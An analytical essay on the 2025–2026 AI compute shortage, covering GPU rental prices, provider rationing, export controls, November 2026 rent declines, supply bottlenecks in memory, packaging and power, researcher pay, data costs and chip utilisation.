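Hourly rents also leave out the terms of the contract. In late 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 percent and started asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. Together, these changes raised the smallest commitment such a customer could make, in dollars, about 3.6-fold. Cloud providers now often want up to 30 percent of a multi-year contract in advance, which on a three-year lease is almost eleven months' rent.

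### Which uses lost capacity

When prices don't rise enough to balance supply and demand, sellers have to ration. In March 2026 Anthropic limited how much its subscribers could use Claude on weekday mornings, California time. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* describes similar limits at the coding services GitHub Copilot and Windsurf. Anthropic's service for software developers worked 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it failed for about 23 hours. The usual standard of 99.99 percent would have allowed 13 minutes of failures over the same period.

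OpenAI closed its video-generation app Sora in April, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "some very tough trades" over projects it lacked the compute to pursue. The closure fits the test of survivors, because generating video takes far more computation than generating text. SpaceX reportedly applied a similar rule when Musk told engineers to put revenue per chip ahead of AI benchmark scores (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*).

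AI companies seem to fail the same test, since the fastest-growing developers are also among the heaviest users of chips. But those developers secured their supply early by signing large contracts, while start-ups have to rent whatever is left. Arcee, which develops open models, lost a deal for both money and computing capacity when its partner's data centre was late.

The output of AI services also moved with the supply of chips. Anthropic doubled a main usage limit on the day it announced the Colossus 1 deal. There is much less evidence that capability moves with chip supply, so the case that compute limits AI progress is weaker than the case that it limits sales. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about its usual pace in 2026, although chips were scarcer than before. Developers may have protected their research by rationing customers' usage, or the shortage may slow capability only after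 a delay.

### Efforts to get round the shortage

While searching for chips, San Francisco Compute, which checks data centres and rents out their capacity, found one cluster in what looked like a converted chicken coop in rural America. Anthropic rented chips from SpaceX and also asked Meta for some, but Meta decided against providing them for the time being. In 2025 a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator couldn't find a suitable contract for a two-month training run, even though it needed only 120 chips. Y Combinator has since opened a cluster for its own start-ups.

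Chinese companies go further to get computing power because export controls keep the best chips from them. They have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, although these cards mostly suit simpler work. A rack of B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China. The $2.2 million difference shows what some Chinese buyers will pay to get round the controls. It is weak evidence of a world shortage, because the price outside China already reflects that shortage.

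In September, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reported that a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server, well above the top listed rent of 87,000 yuan, and found none available. The shadow price of a server was at least 100,000 yuan a month for that customer, so listed rents understated the shortage. Another customer wanted 16 H100 servers but would accept 10 H200 servers instead. One chip can replace another fairly easily, so a shortage of one model spreads to other models.

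### The fall in rents in November

Rents for some chips fell in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". The size of the fall depends on the chip, lease length and cluster size.

The table draws on NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*, tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, ITHome's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' "implied" prices are well above those in the other indices.

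| Data from | Chip and type of price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn | B200, on demand | 8–24 November | −8.8% |
| SemiAnalysis | B300 and GB300, contracts | November | −10% |
| Liquid Compute | B300, hourly rent | Late October to after 19 November | −7% |
| EconoTimes | B200, implied price | Week to 28 November | +4.7% |
| EconoTimes | B300, implied price | Week to 28 November | −5.7% |
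| SpaceX's own offers | Blackwell, small clusters, spot | Reported 25 November | −20 to −35% |
| An unnamed executive | Some top Nvidia chips, multi-year | Weeks before late November | −30 to −40% |

The largest falls come from one seller's offers and one executive's account, so they are weaker evidence than the indices. Even after the drop in Ornn's B200 index, rents were probably about twice their January level, assuming they changed little between late October and 8 November.

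Part of the fall in rents was unrelated to demand for AI. A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires many overseas data centres to get a licence for advanced chips if they serve Chinese customers on a large scale. Companies that had bought thousands of B300s for those customers then needed other buyers. The rule thus lowered rents outside China while making chips scarcer for Chinese developers.

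The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some developers had also rented too much server capacity. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. The shortage may have created some of this surplus, because firms that feared going without had contracted for more than they needed.

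A third possibility is that demand is weakening. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites data from OpenRouter and Ramp showing AI spending levelling off because use hasn't grown enough to offset falling prices. It also relays a report that OpenAI had trouble raising money even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. If money or customers became the binding constraint, many chips could sit idle.

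That had not clearly happened by early December. World Journal also relays TechCrunch's finding that the main indices were still fairly stable, although these draw mostly on data from specialised cloud companies rather than the giants that dominate demand. Investing.com's *Musk* reports that SemiAnalysis itself did not attribute November's fall to weaker demand.

The known surplus was also small. The largest block in these reports is about 50,000 H200s whose lease Anthropic reportedly won't renew, though Musk expects Anthropic to keep renting from SpaceX. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so this block is about 0.3 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, or about what the world adds in a day at recent growth rates.

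### The tightest link in the supply of compute

The supply of compute depends on processors, fast memory, packaging, networks and power, and any of them can be the limit. The share of a component that AI chips already use shows how much more the industry could get by diverting supply from other products. By Epoch AI's estimates, that share was about 12 percent for advanced processors in 2025 but over 90 percent for fast memory and packaging. Diverting everything that remains would raise the supply of processors about eightfold, but the supply of memory and packaging by 11 percent at most. Memory and packaging therefore limit the number of new chips much more than processor factories do, at least until new plants open.

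Power and buildings limit how many finished chips companies can run. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in April 2026 that customers had already claimed all the power available through the end of the year. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. Regulation and local opposition are also delaying new data centres.

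Comparing unsold servers with those already running in data centres can distinguish a power shortage from a shortage of memory or packaging. If power is the tighter constraint, unsold servers should pile up and get cheaper while rents for running ones rise. If memory or packaging is tighter, finished buildings should sit idle for lack of chips. The evidence from November was mixed, because there were unsold servers but rents for many running ones fell. The export rule also makes it hard to interpret, since it forced both kinds of server onto the market.

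Networking may be an even tighter constraint on large training runs. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's claim that clusters of up to roughly 5,000 chips are getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive. He also said that SpaceX was desperate to rent other companies' chips to run its chatbot Grok, so that it could keep the unrented part of Colossus 2 for training. Musk has an interest in high rents, so his word alone isn't strong evidence. But small clusters are enough for running models and not for frontier training, so a surplus of small clusters could plausibly exist alongside a shortage of large, tightly connected ones.

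### What researchers' pay shows

Pay for the best-known AI researchers suggests they are also very scarce. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, who had left to start a company. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Such offers make sense even if compute is the scarcer input. They are partly a result of very high spending on chips, which makes a good researcher worth more to a company. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026, or nearly $12 billion a year. Someone who made that compute 1 percent more productive would be worth almost $120 million a year. If the budget were a tenth as large, the same person would be worth $12 million.

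Researchers' job moves and complaints can show which input they lack. Less than two years after his return, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, but the reports don't establish that the cut made him leave. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has reportedly also been frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. These cases suggest that leading researchers at Google had more ideas than they had compute to test, though every research manager competing for a shared budget has reason to ask for more.

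### What developers pay for data

Licences for existing text are cheap compared with chips. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. Anthropic's original compute deal with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, costs that much every day and a half.

Newer kinds of data cost more. Reinforcement learning needs training environments, such as simulated offices or software projects, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them over the next year. That would be about a twentieth of the company's yearly compute spending at its early 2026 rate. If cost shares reflect elasticities, a given percentage increase in data would improve models much less than the same percentage increase in compute.

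But prices are a poor guide here. Reddit can sell the same posts to many developers at almost no extra cost, so the fee may be far below what a developer would pay rather than go without. Some valuable data has no market price because its owners won't sell it. In December 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic wanted drug data from biotechnology companies, which didn't want to hand it over.

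### How much installed capacity does useful work

A chip can be idle because it has no job or because its job uses only part of its arithmetic capacity. In the second case, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Engineers measure the second kind of waste by model FLOP utilisation, the arithmetic a training run needs divided by the most its chips could have done in that time. For example, 1,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second could do at most 8.64 × 10^23 operations in ten days. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens needs about 3.48 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per token), so if those chips take ten days to train it, utilisation is about 40 percent. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

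To use most of the other 60 percent, developers have to write better software or buy faster memory and networks. Even perfect utilisation would raise the output of the same chips only 2.5-fold, about as much as the world's chip stock grows in nine months.

The first kind of idleness is harder to measure because companies don't publish it. Brokers expect developers to rent out clusters between training runs, which suggests that some now leave them unused. A cluster of 10,000 H100s that could earn $2.74 an hour per chip loses about $660,000 in rent for each day it is idle.

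### Why high rents do not prove that other inputs are idle

GPU rents depend on what all customers will pay, including those who do no research. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* attributes rising rents in China mainly to demand for running finished models. If a coding service becomes more popular, rents can double without any change in how much an extra experiment would teach researchers.

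Rents still give some information about research. A developer can use most chips to serve customers or sublet them, so it should keep a chip on research only if it expects the research to be worth at least as much as those uses. When rents rise 60 percent, the least promising experiments stop being worthwhile, and the ones the developer still runs must have a higher expected value per chip-hour by its own estimate.

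Long contracts hide part of this change. A company that leased H100s for three years at $2 an hour still pays $2 after the market rate has risen to $2.74. Its accounts record the $2, but each hour it uses for research costs it the $2.74 it could have charged someone else. When market rents fall, the company may look short of compute because its bills are still high.

When the price of one input is high, every other input may be scarce too. Suppose a bicycle workshop can get 40 frames and 40 pairs of wheels a week, and the price of bicycles doubles. The workshop will bid more for both, since neither is in surplus. AI companies may similarly be paying more for chips, researchers and data because customers want more AI. Showing that an input is in surplus takes direct evidence, such as idle researchers or text that nobody has the chips to train on.

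Missing ideas have no market price. If a missing idea were the binding constraint on capability, chips could still be expensive, because customers would want to use existing models. The high chip rents of 2026 are therefore good evidence that compute is scarce, but weak evidence that compute, rather than a missing idea, is the binding constraint.

### What a shortage of chips implies for a jump

If chips are scarce because companies are already using nearly all of them, few will be idle when a breakthrough in algorithms occurs. Developers who want to exploit it will have to divert chips from serving customers or from other research.

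A method that saves compute would be valuable immediately. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, halving the compute needed for all its work would have been worth about $25 million a day. The company would probably have used most of the freed chips instead of cancelling them, since it had customers waiting. Across the industry, the same method would add as much computing capacity as about seven months of growth in the chip stock. Cheaper use might even raise chip rents, because customers often respond to a lower price by using much more. *Какая амортизация GPU?* offers this as one explanation for the high rents on old chips.

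A shortage of compute can also create a backlog of untried ideas. Friar's list of projects that OpenAI is not pursuing and the long-term research that Hassabis wanted to run may be examples. If the same compute could suddenly support more experiments, developers could try many of these ideas at once. But managers usually shelve the projects they consider least promising, so ten times as many experiments would probably yield much less than ten times as many useful results.

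The situation would change if rental prices kept falling while chips kept arriving under contracts that run into the 2030s. Idle capacity could then build up even though its owners regretted buying it. The most relevant prices are those for the large, tightly connected clusters that frontier training needs.
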